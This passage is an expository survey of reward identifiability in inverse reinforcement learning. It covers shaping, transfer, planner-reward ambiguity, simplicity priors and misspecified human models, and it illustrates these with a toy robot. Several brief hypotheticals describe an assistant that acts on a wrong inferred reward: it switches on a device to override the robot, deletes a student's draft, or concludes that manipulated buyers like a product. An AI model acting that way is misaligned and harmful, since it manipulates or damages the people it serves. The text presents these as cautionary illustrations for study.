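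Kang calls the anchor a normalization, meaning that it fixes the level of the reward without limiting the preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". I think the disagreement is mostly about what the estimated reward is used for. With any anchor, the estimated reward ranks policies correctly in the environment that produced the data. But forecasts for a changed environment can depend on the anchor, and economists usually want those forecasts. Sometimes there is an outside reason to choose a particular anchor. Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 study of serialized fiction readers by Lee and colleagues, which anchors on quitting because a reader who quits gets nothing more from the series.

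Every noisy policy is also compatible with every discount factor, because the formula for f takes γ as an input and returns a reward for any value between 0 and 1. Suppose one robot values only the next step's reward and gets 1 for reaching the workbench, while another discounts by 0.9 and gets 1/9 for every step it spends there after arriving. Both have a gap of 1 and go left 73% of the time, so their trips don't show whether a robot values rewards beyond the next step.

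Analysts therefore often assume a discount factor. Rawat and Rust report two ways to learn it instead. Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that certain restrictions on the reward make the discount factor identifiable, and Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that watching experts with different planning horizons can reveal both the reward and the discount factor.

Both approaches assume that the agent discounts future rewards by a constant factor per step. People often seem to discount *hyperbolically*, giving a reward t steps away a weight such as 1/(1 + t), which can make their preferences change over time. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) give the example of an agent that gets a reward of −1 for joining a gym, −16 for exercising and 30 afterwards. From home, the plan to join and exercise is worth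 −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home. They prove that when agents discount non-exponentially, even noisy behavior generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

### Watching the agent somewhere else

Changing something and watching the robot again can reveal more about its reward. The three rewards in this example each give a gap of 1 on the original dry floor. The table lists how often a Boltzmann-rational robot goes left at a temperature of 1.

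| Reward | Dry floor, discount 0.9 | Left slips to the cupboard 20% of the time | Dry floor, discount 0.5 | One move left before a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for choosing left, wherever it leads | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 for reaching the workbench | 73% | 69% | 73% | 73% |
| 1/9 for each step spent at the workbench | 73% | 69% | 53% | 50% |

The robot's behavior on the slippery floor shows whether it likes turning left or likes the workbench. No floor can show whether it likes arriving at the workbench or being there, because those two rewards are shaped versions of each other, and shaping doesn't change the robot's behavior under any dynamics. Changing the discount factor does distinguish them, as does setting a deadline that leaves no time to enjoy the workbench.

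Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh named this difference in a 2016 paper on resolving unidentifiability. Ambiguity is *experimental* if it remains only because the observer hasn't tried the right environment. It is *representational* if the competing rewards would lead to the same behavior in every environment, and so represent the same preferences. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh showed that a suitable set of environments identifies, up to scale and shift, a reward that depends only on the state. The observer can then find everything about the reward except its unit and zero point. If the agent is noisy and the observer knows its temperature, the agent's errors also reveal the unit.

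Cao and colleagues ask how much can be learned from just two environments. They assume that the reward depends on the state and action, and that it is the same in both. Their condition on the pair, which they call *value-distinguishing*, concerns the equation

w(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ_s′ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′) for every s and a,

where the marks distinguish the second environment's discount factor and dynamics from the first's. On the left is a change to the reward that has no effect on behavior in the first environment, and on the right is one that has no effect in the second. The pair is value-distinguishing if the two sides can match only when w or w̃ is constant. In other words, apart from adding a constant to the reward, no change goes unnoticed in both places. Under this condition, the two policies identify the reward up to a constant.

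With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward has 400 unknown values and each environment supplies 300 independent probabilities, so two environments can be enough to determine it. The robot's reward has four unknown values, or three if we ignore a constant, but each environment supplies only one probability, so no two floors can determine the reward.

Environments that differ only slightly satisfy the condition but help little in practice. With a 20% slip, it takes about 500 trips for the difference between 73% and 69% to reach twice its standard error. With a 1% slip, the figures are 73.1% and 72.9%, and it takes about 200,000 trips. Cao and colleagues make the general point that if the linear equations the observer has to solve are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

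A known deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. As time runs out, an agent's choices change, and the last ones depend only on immediate rewards and any known payoff at the end. If the reward itself stays the same over time, this shift in choices helps to separate the agent's immediate reward from the value it expects later. Cao and colleagues give an exact condition under which a deadline identifies the reward up to a constant. In a deterministic world, it is enough that the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every other state from there, provided the deadline is far enough away. The robot would meet this condition if it could also wait at the start, and a deadline two steps away would then be enough.

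Predicting behavior in a new environment doesn't always require fully identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues study what can be learned from several experts in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). According to Rawat and Rust's summary, transfer to a new environment is guaranteed when the observed environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, even if the reward is not fully identifiable. This is possible because compatible rewards need to agree only about behavior in the new environment, and can differ in other ways.

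### Using the reward somewhere else

Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who has watched the agent in only one environment has no guarantee that the inferred reward will work in another. Their result depends on a particular way of measuring how different two rewards are.

The distance between two rewards in a given environment is half the straight-line distance between their standardized versions. The standardized version of a reward is the smallest reward, by the sum of squared entries, that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution, rescaled to length 1. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies the same way. The maximum distance, 1, means that the standardized rewards are exact opposites, so the best policy under one is the worst under the other. In the robot's world only the gap matters, so two rewards are at distance 0 if their gaps have the same sign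 and at distance 1 if the signs differ. A reward with no gap is at distance 1/2 from any reward with one. Skalse and Abate also prove that if the distance is small, improving a policy according to one reward can't make it much worse according to the other.

Their theorems cover any observer whose model of the agent is invariant to redistribution, which includes the optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularized models. If the dynamics change in even one state, then any observed policy is compatible with two rewards whose distance in the new environment is 1, or arbitrarily close to 1. The same holds if the discount factor changes and the model is invariant to potential shaping, unless actions have no effect on the next state. So watching an agent in one environment leaves open two reward functions that favor opposite behavior in the other.

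Both failures are easy to produce with the robot. The shaped reward from the earlier table gives 9 for going right and −1 for each step in the cupboard. At a discount factor of 0.9, the penalties cancel the 9. At 0.5, they add up to only −1, so going right is worth 8 and going left is worth 1. A second robot that learned this reward and discounted by 0.5 would head for the cupboard, which the first robot avoided.

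As an example of changed dynamics, suppose there is also a reward of 1,000 for going right and landing at the workbench. This never happens on the dry floor, so no trip there would reveal the reward. If the floor gets slightly wet, so that going right ends at the workbench 1% of the time, going right is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, compared with 1 for going left.

The guarantee can fail completely even when the environments are almost identical, because the hidden part of the reward can be arbitrarily large. If the slip happened once in a million trips, a hidden reward of 10 million would again make going right worth 10. Likewise, if the discount factor moved only from 0.9 to 0.89, a potential of 100 at the cupboard would make going right worth about 9.

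A limit on the size of rewards changes this. If no single reward can exceed 1, a 1% slip adds at most 0.01 to the value of going right, and the move from 0.9 to 0.89 can add only about 0.1 through a potential at the cupboard. Forecasts for nearby environments would then be nearly right, and I suspect that most people who trust such forecasts have some such limit in mind. The limit is a reasonable assumption about many agents' rewards, but trips on a dry floor would look the same if it were false.

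These transfer theorems are consistent with the positive results of Cao and colleagues, and both rest on the same fact. Suppose two rewards explain an agent's behavior equally well on a dry floor but would lead it to behave differently on a wet one. An inference made before seeing the agent on the wet floor may not carry over, but watching the agent there will tell the two rewards apart.

Part of the apparent conflict also comes from different assumptions about what the reward can depend on. Cao and colleagues let it depend only on the state and action, which rules out a special reward for going right and landing at the workbench. After watching the agent in two suitable environments, the observer then knows the reward, up to a constant, for any third. If the reward can also depend on where the agent lands, the observer can learn only averages over the outcomes that occur in each environment.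 If we watched the robot on the dry floor and on one where only left slips, we would still know nothing about a reward it collects when right slips.

Even with the simpler form of reward, one environment isn't enough. Suppose we read the shaped reward as 9 for going right, wherever the robot ends up. If the robot starts slipping to the workbench on 20% of its moves right, it avoids a fifth of the cupboard's penalties on average, so going right is worth 9 − 0.8 × 9 = 1.8 and beats going left. If we had read the 9 as a reward for entering the cupboard, the slip would have changed nothing. This is why Rawat and Rust warn that rewards that fit the same behavior can give different forecasts once the dynamics change.

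Observed behavior can sometimes determine how an agent will behave in a changed environment, even though it doesn't determine the reward. Suppose the robot gets an extra reward of 0.5 for going left on the dry floor. Every compatible reward then has a gap of 1.5, so the robot should go left 82% of the time whichever reward is the true one. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues in 2021 that identifies whole classes of forecasts unaffected by the analyst's normalization.

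### Attempts to transfer anyway

Engineers have tried to build the separation into the learning algorithm. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, one network learns to tell an expert's steps from an imitator's, and the imitator learns to fool it. In 2018, Fu and colleagues made that network's score the sum of a reward term and a potential-shaping term, hoping the reward term would carry over to new settings. In the test, as Rawat and Rust describe it, a simulated four-legged ant learned to walk, and then the experimenters disabled two of its legs. An ant trained by an ordinary adversarial method failed completely, while an ant trained on the separated reward learned a new crawling gait.

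The experiment shows that transfer can work, but the proof behind it has four strong requirements, which Kang lists: the reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact equilibrium. If any of them fails, the ambiguity returns. At the equilibrium, the network's score is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. An economist would start from the same quantity, so adversarial training gets no more information from the data, and the reward is portable because of the restrictions.

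Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first fix a normalization, as economists do. They assume that the expert's reward is the same in a source and a target environment, though the dynamics, discount factor and temperature may all differ. The straightforward method estimates the reward in the source and uses it in the target problem, so any error in the estimate carries over. Hao and colleagues solve both problems together and prove that this cancels the part of the target's error that is proportional to the source's. They confirm the advantage of this method in a simulator of sepsis treatment.

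Their method improves the estimate of a reward that the normalization has already picked out. With infinite data the two methods agree, and a different normalization could lead both to a different treatment policy. A hospital relying on the result would need a medical reason for the normalization, such as knowing what one treatment is worth in each state.

### Rewards inferred from language models

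A language model looks like an ideal subject for these methods. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Choosing a token always adds it to the text, so the dynamics are known and deterministic. The model also chooses by the same exponential rule, and anyone with full access can read its probabilities instead of estimating them from repeated choices.

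Treat the model as an entropy-regularized agent that writes an answer of limited length and doesn't discount. When we add up the rewards from Cao and colleagues' formula along a whole answer, the state values cancel as they do in potential shaping, and only the prompt's value remains. For two answers to the same prompt,

reward(A) − reward(B) = λ × log(probability of A / probability of B).

If the model gives A with probability 60% and B with 40%, A comes out ahead by 0.41λ.

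This calculation treats all answers as equally likely before any reward applies, but developers often fine-tune a model with a penalty for straying from an earlier version. The setup of Hao and colleagues allows for this by including a *reference policy* and penalizing the agent for departing from it, instead of giving a bonus for unpredictability. The inferred reward becomes λ log(π/π_ref), again up to a term for the prompt. Suppose the earlier version gave A 90% of the time and B 10%. A's reward is then λ log(0.6/0.9) = −0.41λ and B's is λ log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39λ. The model's behavior is the same as before, but the inferred reward now favors B, by 1.79λ. Someone who sees only the final model can't tell whether its training favored A or B.

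The method can still estimate differences in reward from how often an agent makes each choice. Arghal and colleagues' language model chose the path with the useless key in 67.3% of runs. For a Boltzmann-rational agent making one choice between two paths, this rate implies that the path with the key is worth more by log(0.673/0.327) ≈ 0.72 times the temperature.

The number is only as accurate as the model of noise used to derive it. If the language model tended to mention objects it had just read about, and moved toward whatever it mentioned, it could take the path with the key just as often without valuing the key.

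## Why behavior cannot separate the planner from the reward

In every example so far, the observer knew how the robot turned a reward into a policy, either optimally or Boltzmann-rationally, and relied on this to infer the reward. Nobody knows this about people, and a model of random noise doesn't capture their mistakes, which are often systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what behavior reveals when the observer has to infer both the planner and the reward.

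As in the earlier theorems, the observer already knows the agent's entire policy π. Rewards depend on the state and action and lie between −1 and 1. The policy is deterministic, so the robot goes left with certainty. An explanation of the policy is a *planner-reward pair* (p, R). The reward R describes what the agent wants, and the planner p describes how well or badly the agent pursues it. The pair is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

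### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward.

With this planner, the robot behaves as if its steering were jammed to the left. It goes left whether its reward favors the workbench, the cupboard or nothing at all. The policy therefore rules out no reward. It also rules out very few planners, only those that never send the robot left, whatever the reward.

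When we knew that the robot was optimal, we could infer from its trip to the left that left was worth at least as much as right. If the robot could have any planner, every reward is compatible with the trip, so behavior settles a claim about the reward only if the claim is true of all rewards or of none. Behavior can still settle conditional claims, such as "If the robot is optimal, it doesn't prefer the cupboard."

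Changing the environment helped when we knew the planner, but it doesn't help when the planner is unknown. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, write the planner as a function of both the environment and the reward. Suppose we watch the robot on a dry floor, on a slippery floor and just before a deadline. A planner that ignores the reward and returns the observed policy in each setting fits everything we saw. Asking the robot what it wants doesn't help either, because its answer is more behavior, and some planner would produce that answer under any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore count this as a third kind of ambiguity, in addition to Amin and Singh's representational and experimental kinds.

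We can also put the problem in terms of probability. The chance of seeing policy π if the reward is R is

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p),

so the observer needs a prior P(p) over planners. Suppose there are finitely many rewards and policies and the observer treats all planners as equally likely. Then every reward makes the observed policy equally likely, and the observer's opinion about the reward never moves. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

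An assistant may not be able to avoid the question by choosing actions that turn out reasonably well whatever the agent wants. The *regret* of a policy under a reward is the best possible expected return minus the policy's expected return. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents that receive corrupted reward signals. Under this bound, every policy has, for some reward, at least half of the largest regret possible in the environment.

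The proof compares any reward R′ with its negative, −R′. A policy's regret under R′ is the best possible return under R′ minus the policy's return, and its regret under −R′ is the policy's return under R′ minus the worst possible return. The two regrets add up to the range from worst to best return, so at least one is half the range or more. Choosing the R′ with the widest range gives the bound.

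For the robot, the widest range comes from a reward of 1 for going left and for every step at the workbench, and −1 for going right and for every step in the cupboard. Going left is then worth 10 and going right is worth −10. An assistant that always sends the robot left has no regret under this reward and a regret of 20 under its negative. An assistant that tosses a coin to choose the direction has an expected regret of 10 under both, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret.

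### Six explanations of one trip

The theorem's planner looks contrived, but many other planners also fit the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner p, written −p, as the planner that does what p would do if every reward had the opposite sign. If p picks the action with the highest return, −p picks the one with the lowest. Whenever (p, R) is compatible with a policy, so is (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel.

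Another example is a *greedy* planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores the future. The copying reward from earlier, which gives 1 for whatever the agent does, makes this planner reproduce any policy. The last column of the table shows the gap in value between left and right.

| Planner | Reward | Account of the robot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest return | 1 for going left | Likes the workbench and goes there | 1 |
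| Picks the lowest return | −1 for going left | Dislikes the workbench, always chooses worst | −1 |
| Picks the lowest return | 1 for going right | Wants the cupboard, always chooses worst | −1 |
| Goes left under any reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing, steering has jammed | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 for going left and for each stay | Wants to do whatever it does | 1 |
| Negative of greedy | −1 for going left and for each stay | Hates whatever it does, always picks what it hates most | −1 |

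Under all six pairs, the robot always goes left. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three *degenerate* pairs, which anyone can build from an agent's policy alone. Negating both the indifferent planner and the zero reward gives the same pair, so that pair adds only one row.

An assistant would act differently toward the robot depending on which row it assumed. With the top row it would clear the path to the workbench, and with the third it would carry the robot to the cupboard. With the zero reward it would have no reason to do anything, and with the copying reward it would help the robot repeat its current behavior, including any mistakes.

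The choice of pair also matters when somebody can influence the agent. Suppose a device makes the robot go right whenever it is switched on. One explanation that fits the robot's full policy, including what it does with the device on, is that the robot is always competent and wants the workbench when the device is off and the cupboard when it is on. Another is that the robot always wants the workbench and the device prevents it from acting on this. An assistant that accepts the first explanation could switch the device on and count the trip to the cupboard as a success. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about manipulative advertising, where a system may conclude from people's purchases that they really like the product. They formally define overriding someone's reward as putting them in a situation where their policy does badly by that reward, so an observer must choose a pair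 before applying the definition.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. One might hope that this preference would favor "likes the workbench and goes there." Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair.

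The length depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the right pair and all other pairs need enormous programs. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann list six basic operations that a sensible language should express briefly:

- apply a planner to a reward, which gives a policy
- turn a policy into the planner that always returns it
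- turn a policy into the reward that copies it
- attach the zero reward to a planner
- attach the greedy planner to a reward
- flip the signs of both halves of a pair

Combining these operations turns any compatible pair into each of the three degenerate pairs. A language is *c-reasonable* if neither these constructions nor the sign flip lengthens the shortest program for a pair by more than c bits. Armstrong and Mindermann don't give a value for c and require only that it be intuitively low.

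Their Proposition 7 is that in a c-reasonable language, each degenerate pair is at most c bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Applying the simplest pair's planner to its reward gives the policy, and the degenerate pair can be built from that policy. By the definition of c-reasonable, these steps add at most c bits. If the simplest pair takes 10,000 bits and c is 100, no degenerate pair takes more than 10,100.

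The sign-flipped pair (−p, −R) differs in complexity from (p, R) by at most c bits (Proposition 8), because flipping the signs adds at most c bits and flipping them again restores the original pair. "Wants the workbench and chooses well" and "dislikes the workbench and chooses badly" are therefore about equally simple explanations.

How much this matters depends on how the observer uses simplicity. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a 10-bit difference changes the probability by a factor of about 1,000. Two pairs of "comparable" complexity can therefore have very different probabilities. The propositions do limit the advantage that simplicity can give a sensible pair over a degenerate one to c bits. Usually a small disadvantage in simplicity soon stops mattering, because rival theories make different predictions and more data can distinguish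 them. These pairs predict exactly the same behavior, so observing more of it never adds to the c bits.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. A penalty on running time may not exclude the greedy planner with the copying reward. This planner runs the policy once for every available action to see which one gets the reward, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a faster one that reads the reward's code, recognizes that it merely copies a policy, and runs that policy once. The indifferent planner doesn't need this shortcut. Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't exclude the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's doesn't exclude the greedy planner. Requiring both to be equally complex doesn't help either, because we can use the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in the others.

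### Is the sensible explanation more complex?

The proofs of Propositions 7 and 8 don't show that a degenerate pair is simpler than a reasonable one, meaning a pair that agrees with human judgments about when people are being rational. The reasonable pair might be the simplest of all, with the degenerate pairs a few bits more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann think the reasonable pair's complexity is well above the minimum, but this is their Conjecture 9, which they support with mostly qualitative arguments.

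The first argument is that a reasonable planner-reward pair has to contain a lot of detail about people's mistakes. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, including why it is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. The second argument is that judgments of rationality vary too much to follow from the policy alone. American and Indian participants explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure that extracts preferences from behavior.

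These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complex, but human behavior is complex too, so the pair may be no more complex than the shortest program that generates the behavior. If people have something like goals, and something like planning that serves them, that program might represent both. The degenerate pairs would then have to include the program and would be slightly longer than the reasonable pair.

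Armstrong and Mindermann's best answer to this uses the map of mistakes, which records how far the agent falls short of its own reward in every situation. A reasonable planner-reward pair yields both the policy and this map, so its program must be about as long as the shortest one that outputs both. That is longer than a program for the policy alone, unless a short addition to the policy's shortest program can output the map. Such an addition exists if that program already contains the right planner and reward, since the map is easy to compute from them. The argument therefore works only if human behavior has a shorter description that doesn't involve goals. Nobody knows whether it does, so the conjecture remains open.

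Even if that were false, the inference would still be hard. An observer would have to find the shortest program, and the program for the sign-flipped pair might be only a few bits longer. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer raised a related worry about the constant c. The draft showed only that the degenerate pairs were within a set of simplest pairs whose size grew exponentially with c, so the reviewer asked for an upper bound on c. The final version still has no bound, but a small c is believable for ordinary programming languages because each basic operation takes only a few lines of code. The same reviewer at first found the conjecture's premise poorly justified, then raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation. The reviewer also considered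 the simplicity results the paper's main contribution, because Everitt and colleagues had already proved something close to the first theorem.

### Would the argument also defeat physics?

The argument can seem to prove too much, because similar reasoning applies to physics, where most people believe that simplicity is a good guide. A physical theory consists of laws and initial conditions, which together produce the history of the universe. We could replace any theory with degenerate laws that produce this history whatever the initial conditions. By the reasoning behind Proposition 7, such a theory is only slightly more complex than the simplest one that fits. We could also insert two errors that cancel, much as in the sign-flipped pair.

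A physicist who could predict the result of every possible experiment would have achieved most of what physics aims to do. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already has the equivalent, since the policy covers every situation the agent could be in, but still doesn't know what would help the agent. Although an engineer would build the same bridge from either of two theories with canceling errors, two planner-reward pairs with canceling signs would lead an assistant to act in opposite ways, because the assistant uses the reward without the planner.

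Physicists sometimes ask what the laws imply for cases that no experiment could reach, and there they may also need assumptions beyond simplicity. The analogy therefore weakens the suggestion that preferences are unusual in needing more than Occam's razor to identify them, but it doesn't provide a way to choose between the rows of the table.

### Why people can read one another

People often agree when they infer each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behavior. They use the term *normative assumptions* for these beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational.

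Agreement among observers is weak evidence that their assumptions are true, since people who shared a false assumption would agree too. These assumptions deserve more trust when the observer resembles the agent. Someone who knows what hunger is like has grounds for guessing why a stranger is opening a refrigerator, but less basis for guessing why a robot is.

In a small world, a single normative assumption can rule out most of the candidates. Suppose the robot does better by its own reward than it would by choosing at random. Then the gap must be positive, which leaves only the top row of the table and the pair of the greedy planner and the copying reward. The copying reward is a shaped version of the reward in the top row, so both rank every policy the same way, and we again know that left is worth more than right.

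In richer settings, the assumption that a person does better than chance leaves many explanations of their behavior possible. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. We would normally say that the student misjudged the work. Someone who assumed that the student overvalued immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and an assistant acting on this might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy rewriting it. Both explanations are consistent with the student doing better than chance.

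### Learning the planner from examples

An observer could try to learn the planner instead of assuming one. Shah and colleagues tested this with a neural network that takes an environment and a reward and outputs a policy. They assumed that the agent plans the same way in similar environments, and they kept the network simple. These two constraints don't rule out the sign-flipped pair, so the researchers also assumed either that the observer knows the agent's reward in some of the environments or that the agent is close to optimal. To use the near-optimality assumption, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

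The simulated agents moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had nonzero rewards. Some agents were optimal, some planned only a few steps ahead, some discounted hyperbolically, and some misjudged probabilities. Including a noisy version of each, there were twelve types of agent. The researchers scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring the true reward earned, as a percentage of the maximum. They also tested how well each learned planner and reward together predicted the agent's moves after the walls were moved.

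| Method | True reward obtained, average of 12 agents | Moves predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume the agent is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner where rewards are known | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

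Learning the planner did better on average than assuming the wrong one. The bottom row is more striking, because without the push toward optimality, the method predicted the agent's moves best of all but inferred a nearly worthless reward. The theorem would lead us to expect this, since the fit to behavior can improve while the reward becomes arbitrary.

On an optimal agent, the learned planners obtained about 87% of the maximum, while an exact planning algorithm that correctly assumed the agent was optimal obtained 98.1%. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for now, the inaccuracy of neural planners outweighed the benefit of learning biases.

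*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids modeling the planner by training a network to map behavior directly to rewards, using examples of behavior paired with the true reward. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it came close to the maximum for every type of agent. In another test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations showed the arm only gesturing toward the goal, without picking anything up. A policy trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrator got no closer than the starting position.

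The network can handle agents that are consistently wrong, such as one that always reaches for a point on the opposite side from its goal, as long as different goals still produce different behavior. If the training examples show robots that want the cupboard and always go left, the network will infer that a new robot going left wants the cupboard. If the examples had shown competent robots, it would infer that the new robot wants the workbench. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data the method reaches the best average answer for agents drawn from the same distribution as the examples. The normative assumptions are in the reward labels and in the claim that the new agent resembles the old ones.

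Programmers know the rewards in a simulation because they wrote them, but they have no such source for real people. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains that it uses simulated people because collecting pairs of real human behavior and reward would first require inferring the rewards, and a mistaken assumption in that inference would go unnoticed. Experimenters can pay people to pursue a stated goal, which provides reward labels for that task, but the observer then has to assume that people plan in the same way when pursuing their own goals.

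Agents that are still learning pose a further difficulty, because their planner changes while the observer watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) compares two assumptions about such agents. The weaker one is that the agent has *no regret*, meaning its average shortfall per step shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then do nearly as well as the agent by guessing that whatever the agent did last is best, but no method can guarantee good estimates of how much the agent values each option. The stronger assumption is that the agent's planner becomes Boltzmann-rational, with a known temperature and increasingly accurate estimates of the rewards. Counting the agent's actions then recovers those values up to the usual constant.

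### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Any assumed model of people will be wrong to some degree, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward gets worse as the model's errors grow. Chan and colleagues simulated agents with various biases in small random environments and had an observer infer each agent's reward from 64 possibilities. When the observer treated a systematically biased agent as merely noisy, the inferred reward was sometimes worse than a guess made before seeing any behavior. Knowing the right type of bias but not its exact strength often gave much better results than assuming noise.

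They also found that a biased agent can reveal more than a rational one if the observer has the right model. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so watching it removed almost none of the observer's uncertainty about the reward. A driver who planned three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if its reward gave enough weight to speed, and watching it removed about half of the uncertainty. The noisy robot's errors were informative for the same reason, since its behavior also varied more with its reward.

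Skalse and Abate work out which errors about the planner each standard model tolerates. An observer who wrongly assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational will still infer a reward with the right optimal policies if and only if, in every state, the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best actions most often. The observer will get the whole ordering of policies right only if the agent really is Boltzmann-rational, though its temperature can differ from the one assumed. If the ordering has to be right, the entropy-regularized model tolerates only a wrong weight on the entropy bonus. The optimality model tolerates no errors.

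Suppose the workbench is worth 1, the cupboard 0.5 and the window 0. The robot visits them on 60%, 10% and 30% of its trips, going to the window more often than the cupboard because the window is on its usual route. A Boltzmann observer correctly infers that the workbench is best but ranks the window above the cupboard. If habit took the robot to the window most often, the observer would also get the best destination wrong.

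Confusing the two standard noisy models can be just as bad. Suppose that going right is worth 1, going left is worth 0, and the workbench holds the two identical tools from the earlier example. An entropy-regularized robot with a weight of 1 goes left 99.5% of the time because of the bonuses it collects there. An observer who assumes the robot is Boltzmann-rational at a temperature of 1 concludes that left is worth 5.2 more than right, even though the reward favors right.

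Skalse and Abate also prove that for any continuous model of the agent, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can lead to an inferred reward at the maximum distance from the true one. At a temperature of 1, a robot with a gap of 0.01 goes left 50.25% of the time and one with a gap of −0.01 goes left 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference. The proof, like this example, relies on rewards close to zero, and Skalse and Abate note that we could reasonably exclude these by setting a minimum size. An incorrect discount factor is harder to dismiss, since even a tiny error in it removes the guarantee, for the same reason that changing it from 0.9 to 0.89 could reverse the robot's choice in a new setting.

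Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They prove that for agents that choose from a continuous range of actions, the error in the inferred reward can be very large however close the assumed planner is to the true one. But the proof alters the agent's probabilities at exactly the actions in the data, which real biases are unlikely to do. Their main theorem is that under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the average divergence between the true and the assumed planner, where c measures how sharply behavior responds to the reward. Roughly, the condition requires that if an action becomes less attractive as a reward grows, it doesn't become attractive again as the reward grows further. In grid environments and a lunar landing game, with simulated biases and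 with data from real people, small errors in the planner did not produce large errors in the reward.

The theorem assumes that a unique reward fits the data best, so it sets aside the ambiguity of the earlier sections. Its multiplier can also be large, because a nearly perfect robot's behavior barely changes with its reward. For a Boltzmann-rational robot at temperature 1, 2/c is about 44 if the gap can reach 3 and about 300 if it can reach 5. The theorem also uses the divergence between the two planners at the agent's true reward. An observer who knows only the policy can't calculate this, because a wrong planner with a wrong reward can match the policy exactly.

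## When the agent's beliefs are unknown too

So far we have assumed that the robot knows the workbench is on the left and the cupboard is on the right. Without that assumption, its behavior doesn't determine its goal, even if it is perfectly rational. It may go left because it likes the workbench, or because it wants the cupboard and thinks the cupboard is on the left.

Suppose the robot gives probability q to the true layout and 1 − q to the reverse one. Let d be how much more the workbench is worth to it than the cupboard, so d is negative if it prefers the cupboard. From the robot's point of view, the gap in value between going left and going right is

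gap = q × d + (1 − q) × (−d) = (2q − 1) × d.

If a Boltzmann-rational robot with a temperature of 1 goes left 73% of the time, its expected reward for going left is 1 higher than for going right. If nothing it sees on its trips changes its belief, every row of this table fits its behavior.

| Probability the robot gives to the true layout | Workbench's value minus cupboard's | Gap |
|---|---|---|
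| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 60% | 5 | 1 |
| 25% | −2 | 1 |
| 0% | −1 | 1 |

Since 2q − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the trips still show that the two places differ in value by at least 1 and that the robot isn't completely unsure which is which. But they don't determine which place it prefers. False beliefs are one kind of error a planner can contain, and fewer reward functions fit the behavior if the planner's only errors are false beliefs than if the planner can be arbitrary. For example, if the robot cared only about not turning left, no belief about the layout would make it go left more often than right.

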